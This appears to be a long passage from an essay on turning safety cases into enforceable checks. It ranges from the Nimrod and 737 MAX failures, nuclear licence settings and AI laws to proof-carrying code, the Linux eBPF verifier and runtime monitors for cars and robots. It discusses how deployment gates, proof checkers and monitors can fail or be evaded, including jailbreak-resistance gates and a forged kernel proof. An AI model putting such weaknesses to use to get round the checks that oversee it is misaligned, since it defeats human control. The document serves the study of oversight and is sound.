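In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and his 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, concluded that escaped fuel had ignited on part of a hot-air duct. This danger had been present in the design for decades.

BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified". People involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

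The system on the 737 MAX no longer matched its documents, whereas the Nimrod's safety case had never adequately described the aircraft. A program could easily have rejected any safety case that still contained open hazards, which might have exposed the unfinished work. But a hurried team can get past such a check by marking the hazards closed. An interlock could have removed the source of ignition by shutting off the hot air before refuelling began. Engineers would have built one only if they had noticed that fuel could reach the duct, and finding such dangers was the purpose of the safety case.

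The Nimrod example therefore supports binding proofs less than the 737 MAX does. It does weaken the argument for relying on expert judgement, since experts had prepared and reviewed the safety case.

### How a nuclear licence turns analysis into settings

Nuclear regulators in the United States have a way of making a safety document control a machine. A federal rule known as 10 CFR 50.36 requires every reactor licence to include technical specifications, which must be derived from the plant's safety analysis. The limit on coolant pressure in a common type of reactor, the pressurised water reactor, shows how this works:

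1. The applicant submits a safety analysis report. Among other things, it calculates how far the pressure would rise in various accidents, for example if the turbine suddenly stopped taking heat away.
2. From this analysis comes a safety limit, a value that the pressure must not exceed if the pipes and vessel that hold back radioactive material are to stay intact. A typical figure is 2,735 pounds per square inch. If the pressure exceeds it, the operator must shut the reactor down and needs the regulator's permission to restart.
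3. The applicant chooses a setting for the automatic device that shuts down the reactor. The device must act early enough to correct the problem before the pressure reaches the safety limit, so a typical setting is about 2,385. The gap allows for instrument errors and for the pressure to keep rising briefly after the device acts.
4. The specifications state what equipment must be working, such as the minimum number of pressure sensors. If too few work, the operator must shut down or take the remedial action that the specifications allow.
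5. They also require regular tests and calibration, so that the device keeps acting at the right pressure.
6. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes the specifications part of the licence. The operator needs a licence amendment to change them, although a separate rule permits departures in some emergencies.

The safety analysis stays in a file, but one of its results becomes a number in a device that can stop the reactor. This doesn't require a formal proof, but if the analysis contained one, the same steps could build its conclusions and assumptions into the plant.

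The device enforces the pressure limit in seconds, and the law protects the device through inspectors and licence conditions, which deter the operator from changing the setting or letting the sensors decay. If the 737 MAX's certificate had fixed the limit on MCAS in this way, Boeing would have needed the FAA itself to approve an amendment before raising it to 2.5 degrees. The FAA would then have known about the change, though it might still have made the wrong decision.

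The method depends on finding a few measurable quantities that indicate danger. Bloomfield and Rushby note that nuclear protection systems limit pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow, and so don't need detailed sensing of the core. An AI agent's total spending might similarly indicate the risk of financial losses. No comparable measurement exists for whether an AI model's advice is manipulative.

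### What AI law asks for

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed AI law, and it works mainly through documents. Its strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or act as safety components in machinery. Before selling such a system, the provider must prepare technical documentation, which it must then keep up to date, covering the system's purpose, design, testing, risk management and arrangements for human oversight.

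The system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most uses on the Act's own list of high-risk purposes. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed an independent check under other safety laws. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The 737 MAX shows the risk of leaving assessment to the maker. JATR found that the FAA at first retained approval of MCAS-related safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. JATR believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

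These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had documentation duties since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

Some of the Act's high-risk rules concern the running system. The system must be able to record events automatically, and people must be able to oversee it and stop it. A log helps investigators afterwards, and a stop button works if someone notices the problem in time. Neither automatically blocks an action that exceeds a limit in the documentation. A provider may build a gate that does this to meet its duty to reduce risks, and may file a formal proof as evidence, but the Act doesn't specifically require either.

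California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers the largest developers of the most powerful models. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to build the framework's limits into the model or the computers that run it.

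Under both laws, the developer writes the rules that will bind it. California allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A nuclear operator needs the regulator's approval to change its technical specifications, so its documents restrict it much more. In 2024, before either law took effect, Bloomfield and Rushby examined several company and national frameworks and found only weak forms of assurance, such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers reduced risks mainly by adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse, and the frameworks did not mention separate, well-verified components to guard the AI.

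### Safety cases that change with the system

An operator that must keep its safety case up to date can use evidence from service. For very reliable systems, it is almost unavoidable to rely on some of this evidence. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft model, which works out to about one per billion flying hours. Testing a single copy for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years.

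Bloomfield and Rushby explain how a safety case makes the problem manageable. If an assessor knows only that a system has run for *n* hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *n* without failure is about even. If a good safety case has already made the assessor 95 percent confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, the same *n* hours support a prediction of about 10*n* hours without failure. So if the few copies in use will run for a combined 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to begin. The first year's experience then supports a prediction for a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

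This reasoning requires the system to stay much the same, because hours flown with the old software are weaker evidence about the new version. The initial confidence must also be justified. Thirty years of flying made people confident in the Nimrod, but nobody had properly examined how fuel might reach the hot duct. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the calculation applies at all to AI based on machine learning, since engineers don't understand its inner workings well enough to have that initial confidence. The approach is also unsuitable where the first serious failure would be intolerable, because some of the evidence comes from use.

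A team that releases a new AI model every week also can't rewrite a long safety case by hand each time. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes breaking the safety case into small records that a computer can read. Each record lists a property, how the developer measured it, the result, the test conditions and where to find the evidence. It also contains a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model file. If the file changes, its hash no longer matches, so the old record can't serve as evidence for the new model. A check like this on the 737 MAX's software and safety assessment would have shown that the assessment belonged to an earlier design.

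Software combines the records for the parts of a system and compares the results with a safety policy. One sample policy requires a score above 0.95 for resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). If a result falls short, an automatic gate blocks deployment. Zhao demonstrated this in a prototype for a system that looks up documents before answering questions. This makes the safety case technically binding at release, even though most of its evidence comes from tests.

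The rules for combining records need expert scrutiny. Zhao gives the example of two image classifiers that vote on each answer. One scores 0.8 for robustness against attack and the other 0.6, and Zhao's "conservative" rule assigns the pair the lower score. But if the attacks fool the two classifiers on different images, both are right on only 40 percent of the images. If every tie then went to the wrong answer, the pair would really score 0.4, but a gate set at 0.5 would let it through because the rule had assigned it 0.6.

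The gate also applies only when the developer tries to release a model. If users discover a new jailbreak the next day, the recorded score is out of date, but the model keeps running until someone repeats the test and withdraws it.

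## Checking a proof before software may run

Zhao's release gate compares test scores with a policy. A stricter gate would let a program run only if it came with a valid proof. This would work only if the second premise holds, that machines can check proofs reliably and with little computation. Computer scientists have been testing this premise since 1996, first on programs of a few dozen instructions and more recently inside Linux.

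### How proof-carrying code works

An operating system's kernel can read and write all of a computer's memory. Some applications run much faster if they can place a little of their own code inside the kernel, but a mistake in that code could corrupt the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the kernel accept such code from anybody who also supplies a proof that it is safe. Proof-carrying code, as they called it, works as follows:

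1. The host (here the kernel) publishes a safety policy. The policy explains how to turn any program into a statement that its producer must prove, and which rules of logic the proof may use. It also lists the precondition, meaning the facts that the host guarantees whenever it calls the program.
2. The producer writes the program, derives the statement, proves it and attaches the proof to the machine code.
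3. The host derives the statement again from the machine code it has received, and checks that the attached proof establishes exactly that statement.
4. If the proof passes, the host runs the code as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps two numbers for each user, a tag and a data value. The user's program may read both but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. The kernel gives the program the tag's address, *a*, and the data is at *a* + 8. The precondition is therefore that both addresses are readable and that *a* + 8 is writable if the tag isn't zero.

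The program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data when the tag permits. To derive the statement, the host works backwards from the last instruction. Each instruction that reads from memory adds the condition that its address is readable, and each one that writes adds the condition that its address is writable. Where the program branches, the conditions for a path apply only if the program would take that path. For this program, the producer must prove that whenever the precondition holds:

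- *a* + 8 is readable;
- *a* + 8 − 8 is readable;
- if the tag at *a* + 8 − 8 isn't zero, *a* + 8 is writable.

The expression *a* + 8 − 8 appears because the program finds the tag by stepping back from the data. The proof has to show that this expression equals *a*. That step needs a separate rule, because the processor's numbers wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, and the equation holds only if *a* is in the valid range. The rest of the proof follows from the precondition. The checker validated the whole proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

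Because the host derives the statement that must be proved, a producer can't pass the check by proving an easier one. Tampering with the program on its way to the host can't get unsafe code past the check either. If someone removes the test on the tag, the host derives a different statement, which the old proof doesn't prove. If the old proof is still valid for the altered code, that code is also safe, so the host doesn't need a signature or any knowledge of who wrote the program. But "safe" means only that the program obeys the policy. If someone changed the program to add 2 instead of 1, the host would still run it.

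### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide whether an application should receive each packet of data arriving from a network. Their policy let a filter read the packet and write only to 16 bytes of scratch memory. A filter could jump only forwards in its code, which guaranteed that it would finish. They wrote four filters by hand and ran them on a 175 MHz processor.

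| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size including proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, but they let the filters run without any safety checks. On 200,000 packets recorded at Carnegie Mellon University, the filters were about ten times faster than filters for the BSD Packet Filter, the standard system, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. They were about 25 percent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. The TCP filter's speed made up for the time spent checking its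 proof after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD system, and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

The checker was about five pages of C code. Checking these filters therefore took little effort, and a careful programmer could have read the whole checker in an afternoon.

The filters were an easy case because they had no loops. To prove anything about a loop, the producer usually needs an invariant, a fact that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee's software couldn't find invariants, so they wrote them by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes checksums. Its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version. They also warned that a proof can in principle grow exponentially with the program's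 length, although this hadn't happened in their examples.

### Why the producer supplies the proof

Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the producer, rather than the host, can prove a program safe, and only has to do it once, before delivery, however many times the program later runs. Necula and Lee's simple theorem prover needed 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times longer than checking the proof, and sometimes it got stuck until a programmer gave it a new fact about arithmetic. A kernel can't wait for such a prover to finish. The producer can also insert a test before a memory access that is hard to prove safe, which slows the program slightly but makes the proof easy.

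A host working alone also cannot correctly judge the safety of every program. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. A similar argument applies to safety. For any program M, one can write a second program that simulates M harmlessly and erases the disk if the simulation finishes. The second program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. So a host that always reaches a decision and never accepts an unsafe program must reject some safe ones.

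A producer who supplies a proof can get some of those programs accepted. Suppose a program erases the disk only if it finds a counterexample to a theorem. The host is unlikely to discover by itself that no counterexample exists, but the producer can attach a proof of the theorem.

### The finite-rulebook theorem

In November 2026, a new theorem applied these limits to AI agents. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads the code and decides which of them may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

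- The programs are deterministic, can express any computation, and have no limit on time or memory.
- The rules judge only a program's visible behaviour.
- Every verdict rests on finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Under these assumptions, no pair of rulebooks can correctly sort all programs by whether they ever perform a forbidden action. The gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the violation occurs, but no rulebook lets it certify all the safe programs without also certifying an unsafe one. Checking that a program publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it receives, or that it eventually answers every request, is harder still, because for either rule no rulebook can capture exactly the permitted programs or exactly the forbidden ones.

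Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify, provided the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. The constructed program searches for evidence that would certify it under the rulebook, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and perform the forbidden action, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. The evidence therefore doesn't exist, and the program searches forever, which is safe. This program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checker. If someone adds a rule to cover it, the same construction produces another program that the enlarged rulebook cannot certify.

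The theorem still applies when a program's producer supplies a proof, because a proof is the kind of evidence it covers. Pérez-Acle lists proof-carrying code among the methods that exclude infinitely many safe programs. One of his examples is a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and misbehaves if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Its producer would have to prove the conjecture before the program could run, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742.

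However, the theorem only rules out a single method that can certify every safe program, and a useful gate doesn't need one. Individual programs can still be proved safe, as Necula and Lee showed with four filters. A producer whose program has no known proof can often write another that does the same job and has one. Pérez-Acle's own simulations suggest that the difficult cases are rare unless someone constructs them deliberately. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, methods that never give a wrong verdict settled the safety question for 98.2 percent. Results for such short programs are weak evidence about real software, though.

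If a program may run only for a limited time, the checker can run it in isolation for the full period and see what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program must take nearly that long on some of them. A faster checker must leave some programs undecided, which in practice means rejecting them.

### Linux's eBPF verifier

Linux has had such a check since December 2014. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the running kernel, for example to drop attack traffic or measure performance. The name stands for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", although *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) says the older packet filter didn't influence its design. A part of the kernel called the verifier must accept each eBPF program before it runs.

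The verifier checks that the program never accesses memory outside its permitted areas and never reveals the kernel's private data to users. The program must release everything it has reserved before it exits, and it may hold only one lock at a time, so that two programs can't block each other forever. The program must also finish. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program, tracking the range of values each variable could have, and rejects the program if the paths take too many instructions to explore.

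The producer supplies no proof, so the verifier has to find the whole argument itself. The reasoning behind Rice's theorem implies that it must reject some safe programs, and it rejects some very simple ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program with an 800-byte buffer. The program writes *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − *u* bytes directly after them. The second write can't go beyond the end of the buffer, because *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. But the verifier stores the second write's starting position and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800, without recording that both depend on *u*. It therefore calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

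Developers often have trouble fixing these rejections. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 of them. They found that the error message shows where verification stopped, which may not be where the program lost the information the verifier needed. A compiler can also cause a rejection by translating the same source code into different but equivalent instructions.

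Accepting an unsafe program is more serious, because the program then runs inside the kernel. According to Gbadamosi and colleagues, attackers have repeatedly exploited eBPF bugs, and the developers responded by disabling access for ordinary users by default. As a result, the verifier, which was meant to make untrusted code safe, now mostly checks code from people the system already trusts.

The verifier is hard to keep correct because it is large and changes with every kernel release. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported at least 73 bug fixes to the verifier's main file between versions 6.3 and 6.13, though many of these bugs may have been unrelated to safety. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) spent four years using automated methods to prove that the verifier tracks values correctly. They found that some of the tracking operations give wrong results on their own, and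 that a later step corrects them. Someone who changed that step without knowing this could easily make the verifier unsafe.

### Handing the kernel a proof

The obvious remedy is for producers to supply the arguments that the verifier can't find. Hao Sun offered Linux developers a way to do this in November 2025. As Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, explains, the verifier first analyses a program as usual. When it can't confirm that an operation is safe, it works out the exact condition that must hold and sends it to a solver outside the kernel. The solver looks for a proof and the kernel checks it. If the proof is valid, the verifier continues from where it stopped. The solver may contain more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel doesn't have to trust any of them.

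For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. It assumes that the second write goes past byte 800, then shows that the write must end at *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800, which is a contradiction. Most steps only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

With supplied proofs, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79 percent. Sun (2025) said he chose the programs by starting from 1,588 program files and removing those that the verifier analysed in the same way. The figure therefore applies to a varied set of rejected programs, and doesn't show what share of all eBPF programs would benefit. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds, which is acceptable for a program that loads once and then runs for weeks.

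Sun's checker has about 5,000 lines of code, far more than Necula and Lee's five pages. It also adds to the trusted base, since the old verifier remains in place and a mistake in either could let an unsafe program through. While trying to describe the checker formally, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some of its inference rules were wrong, it accepted some steps without checking them, and it sometimes accessed memory incorrectly. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof that the checker would accept.

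Cai and colleagues then wrote a replacement called Keel and proved it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Keel accepts a proof only if the operation is safe under the conditions the verifier stated. Its running time and memory use grow only in proportion to the size of its input, so an attacker can't stall the kernel with an enormous proof. In tests on 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted everything that Sun's checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that Sun's checker had rejected. It also rejected the forgeries and was 1.3 times faster overall. The guarantee still depends on the verifier stating the right conditions and on the compiler translating Keel correctly.

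The second premise therefore needs a qualification. Checking has taken little computing time in all of these experiments, but a checker isn't reliable just because it is much smaller than the prover. Engineers should verify the checker too, and Keel shows they can do so without making it slower.

Other designs would take over more of the verifier's work. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, has programmers annotate their source code with the facts that a proof needs. A special compiler carries these annotations into the finished program, where a small checker uses them. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) would have the kernel only check the arguments it receives instead of searching for them, as Necula and Lee intended. Fink's prototype covers part of eBPF, and he considers it an open question whether developers can maintain a shared safety policy. The policy would have to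 describe every kernel function that an eBPF program can call, and those functions keep changing. Necula and Lee needed only a few lines to describe what a packet filter could do.

### Re-running proofs whenever the code changes

A software company can use a weaker version of this gate without changing anybody's computer. It keeps the proofs alongside the source code and re-runs them after every change. If a proof fails, the change can't go into the next release.

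Amazon does this for s2n, its software for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Chudnov, Collins and colleagues described the system in *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (2018). One of the proofs shows that the code for detecting altered messages computes exactly what a mathematical specification requires. After most changes, automated tools redo the proofs with little or no help from the developers. This matters because developers would soon want to switch off a check that required weeks of expert work after every small edit.

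Because every release depends on the proofs, they can't go out of date unnoticed the way the 737 MAX's safety assessment did. A proof can fail because the new code is wrong, or because a harmless reorganisation of the code keeps the proof tool from completing it, and somebody has to find out which before the release.

The drawback is that the check happens at the company, so the customer has to trust that the company ran the proofs, that nobody overruled them, and that the delivered program came from the source code that passed. A signature on the program can help with the last point. Re-running proofs therefore helps catch honest mistakes but does little against a dishonest supplier. With proof-carrying code, the customer's machine checks the machine code itself, so the customer doesn't need to trust the company.

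### How far AI has cut the cost

Until recently, few producers could have supplied a proof even if a gate had required one. The seL4 microkernel has only about 8,700 lines of C code, yet Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that it took years of expert work on its specification "before a single proof mattered". AI has since greatly reduced the work of writing the proofs themselves. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues report that their system, which combines a language model with conventional proof tools, proved up to 77.6 percent of a set of theorems from seL4. The saving in labour would be less than 77.6 percent, because the seL4 team had already worked out which theorems were needed and the remaining ones probably include many of the hardest. Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries show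 that AI can also do this work on software that nobody designed with proofs in mind.

Runtime Verification uses AI to prove properties of Linux components written in the programming language Rust. Lean checks every proof, according to the company's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*. Where the company's tools can't handle a piece of code, its engineers write a model of it and add checks that run during compilation to keep the model consistent with the original.

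Tolmach and Klaus, who also work for Runtime Verification, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They cite a benchmark in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored almost 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

Proof-carrying code is much less exposed to this problem, because the host derives the statement to be proved directly from the machine code. An AI that writes the proof can't misdescribe the program or choose a more convenient theorem. Experts still have to get the policy right, but one policy for memory safety can serve thousands of programs. Easily produced AI proofs are therefore most useful for general rules that apply to all software. To prove that a particular payroll program pays people correctly, someone has to define "correctly" for that program, which may now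 take more work than the proof.

### Why large neural networks are out of reach

A language model consists of a fairly short program and billions of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. The program mostly multiplies and adds these numbers in a fixed order. A producer could prove that the program stays within its own memory and always finishes, and the same proof would cover any set of weights of the same size. But that proof couldn't show whether the model would help someone build a weapon, because that depends on the weights.

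To use proof-carrying code against a model's dangerous answers, the host would need a policy that precisely separates them from harmless ones, and nobody knows how to write one. Even with such a policy, the producer would have little to build a proof from. A programmer who writes a loop usually knows why it never runs past the end of its buffer, and can state the reason as an invariant. Training, however, produces weights that work well on the training data without any explanation that a proof could use.

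Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a way around this. They would let neural networks discover useful knowledge and algorithms, use AI to convert these into ordinary code, and run only that code, with its proof. This could work for skills that fit into a program short enough to analyse, but nobody has converted a large language model in this way. Proofs about each of a model's actions avoid the problem because they don't require analysing its weights. Russell proposed chips that run only software with a safety proof. If the proof had to cover only memory use, these chips would run both harmless and dangerous language models.

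## Keeping a physical system within the conditions of its proof

Linux checks an eBPF program once, before it runs. One check isn't enough for a proof about a car or a drug pump, because brakes, roads and clocks can change while the system is running. The third premise therefore depends largely on runtime monitors, and there are mathematical limits on what a monitor can enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce

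Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows only what the program has done so far. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider showed that the monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

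1. Each run of the program obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. The pain pump's hourly limit is one, because a sixth dose within the hour breaks it at a definite moment and no later event can undo that. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and halt the program if it then tries to send a message.

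"Every patient who asks for pain relief eventually gets it" is not a safety property, because however long a patient has waited, relief might still come. A rule against leaking secrets fails the first condition. If a program prints the number 7, the monitor can't determine whether this reveals a secret without information about what the program would have printed if the secret had been different.

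A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce every safety property. Suppose no user may wait more than 60 seconds for a shared resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program doesn't prevent it, because the clock keeps running. Schneider points out that if the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program. A moving car poses the same difficulty, because it keeps rolling after a monitor halts its software.

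Monitors for physical systems therefore usually need the power to change actions, for example by replacing "accelerate" with "brake". Monitors that can insert actions or hold them back can also enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Suppose a shop must deliver whatever its customers pay for. A monitor that can only halt the shop's software can't enforce this rule if the shop takes the money and then does nothing, but one that holds each payment until the goods arrive can. No monitor can control the weather, though, so a car's monitor has to make sure that the car is still safe when the road gets wet.

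Schneider also notes that a monitor may enforce a stricter rule than the intended one. The intended rule still holds, but the monitor blocks some harmless behaviour. In the extreme case it blocks everything, like the pump whose frozen clock stopped all further doses.

### From a proof to a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates its method for deriving monitors with a water tank that holds at most *m* litres and must never overflow. A controller measures the water level *x* at least once every ε seconds and then chooses a flow *f*, positive for filling and negative for draining. The model allows the controller to drain up to 1 litre per second or fill at up to (*m* − *x*)/ε, the rate at which the tank would be exactly full ε seconds later. If a 10-litre tank holds 9 litres and the controller acts every 2 seconds, it may add at most half a litre per second.

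The method works as follows:

1. Engineers prove that every run of the model is safe. For the tank, this means that the level always stays between 0 and *m*.
2. ModelPlex then asks a different question: could at least one run of the model lead from the previous measurements to the current ones?
3. A theorem prover simplifies this question as far as it can in advance. It can't answer it completely, because the answer depends on measurements that nobody has taken yet. What remains is a formula that contains only ordinary arithmetic.
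4. While the system runs, a computer puts the measurements into the formula. If the formula is true, the system has done something the model allows, and the safety proof covers it.
5. If the formula is false, a fallback controller takes over. For the tank, it drains water.

The tank's formula has three parts. The chosen flow must be within the permitted range. The new level must equal the old level plus the flow times the elapsed time. The level must not be negative, and at most ε seconds may have passed. Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements satisfies the formula, the system is safe at each measurement.

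The formula from the proof detects a bad decision while the tank still has room. A monitor that checks whether the tank has overflowed would be easier to write, but it would react only after water had spilled.

ModelPlex can produce three monitors. A controller monitor checks each decision before the machine carries it out. A model monitor checks afterwards whether the physical world behaved as the equations predicted. A prediction monitor determines whether the system could become unsafe before the next check if the world deviated from the equations by up to a stated amount.

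Mitsch and Platzer simulated the tank with a controller that acted every two seconds. Four seconds into the run, the controller selected an unsafe flow, and the controller monitor triggered the fallback, which drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an extra 0.05 litres per second flowed in. The controller monitor didn't intervene because the controller's command was acceptable. The model monitor detected the wrong level at 14 seconds and triggered the fallback in time to keep the tank from overflowing.

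These checks take very little computing. The time to evaluate a formula is proportional to its length, and the controller monitors for the tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed limiter contained 12 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations. Generating each monitor took at most 23.4 seconds with the faster of two methods, and engineers only have to do this once.

### A car approaching an obstacle

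Fulton and Platzer give the controller monitor for their car approaching a stationary obstacle. Suppose that nothing disturbs the car and that it is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks the controller's decisions every 0.1 seconds.

If the monitor lets the car accelerate, it can't intervene until the next check. The car therefore needs enough room to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. With speed *v*, acceleration *A*, braking *B* and time between checks *T*, the gap must be greater than

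*vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*).

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before the next check, 2 + 0.01 = 2.01 metres. By then the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s, so it needs 20.2²/10 = 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away.

If the gap is 42.9 metres and the controller requests acceleration, the monitor allows it. At the next check the gap is 40.89 metres and the car needs 40.80 metres to stop. The monitor rejects further acceleration, the fallback brakes, and the car stops about 9 centimetres from the obstacle. If the gap had been 42.7 metres at the start, the monitor would have rejected the first request. The car would have braked from 20 m/s, which takes 40 metres, and stopped with 2.7 metres to spare.

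Now suppose that the road is wet and the brakes deliver only half as much.

| | Dry road (braking 5 m/s²) | Wet road (braking 2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the next check | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Distance needed to stop from 20.2 m/s | 40.8 m | 81.6 m |
| Gap needed before accelerating | 42.8 m | 83.6 m |

With a gap of 42.9 metres, the controller monitor works as designed and still lets the car accelerate, because its formula uses the braking strength for a dry road. The car then brakes as hard as it can and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

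After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the car should have slowed from 20.2 to 19.7 m/s, but it is still going at 19.95 m/s. If the speedometer is accurate enough, a model monitor would detect the difference at once and trigger the fallback. But the fallback is to brake, and the brakes are already fully on, so the car still needs 80 metres to stop and has only 39 left.

The third premise is therefore too weak. Detecting that an assumption has failed helps only if the fallback can still keep the system safe. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge this limit in their own method, where the fallback guarantees safety only if the real system deviates from the model by no more than a known amount. If the deviation could be arbitrarily large, the fallback can't guarantee safety, and the monitor can only trigger the best available response as early as possible.

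The car's designers could assume the worst and put 2.5 m/s² into the formula permanently. The car would then be safe on both roads, but in dry weather it would not accelerate at some distances that are safe. In busy traffic, other cars would keep moving into the gap. Ice could reduce the braking further, so the designers would have to decide how slippery a road the car must handle.

Engineers could also measure the road before the car needs its brakes, for example with a sensor that detects water. The car could then switch to the wet-road formula in time and slow down. With 42.8 metres of clear road and weak brakes, it could safely accelerate at any speed up to about 14 m/s. The guarantee would then depend on the sensor working instead of the road being dry. That may be easier to ensure, but engineers would have to test the sensor to establish it.

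### Carrying the proof down to machine code

The car's formula uses exact numbers, but a computer has to round them. The programmer who translates the formula into code and the compiler that turns that code into machine instructions can also introduce errors. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closes these gaps with a set of tools that turns a proved model into machine code for the monitor and the fallback, with proofs that each translation preserves safety.

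To deal with rounding, VeriPhy stores a lower and an upper limit for every number, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If a robot needs 5.50 centimetres and has between 5.49 and 5.51, the result is unknown. VeriPhy treats this as a failure and uses the fallback, so rounding can make the robot stop slightly early but never late. The CakeML compiler, which has its own correctness proof, produces the machine code.

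Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. The robot measured the distance ahead with a laser and chose a new speed at least every 0.22 seconds. At top speed it could travel up to 5.5 centimetres in that time, so the monitor let it keep driving only if it had at least that much room. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. One of the controllers was deliberately faulty and accelerated to top speed near the obstacle. The monitor rejected the unsafe command, and the fallback stopped the robot about 2.6 centimetres short of the obstacle. The monitor also didn't raise excessive false alarms, so it wasn't preventing collisions simply by keeping the robot still.

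The proof treats the sensor readings as exact, but the laser could be off by as much as 3 centimetres, so the team added a safety margin of about that size. The laser also detected only about 94 percent of obstacles under typical indoor conditions. If it misses one, the monitor receives the wrong distance and may approve a movement that causes a collision, even if the compiler is correct.

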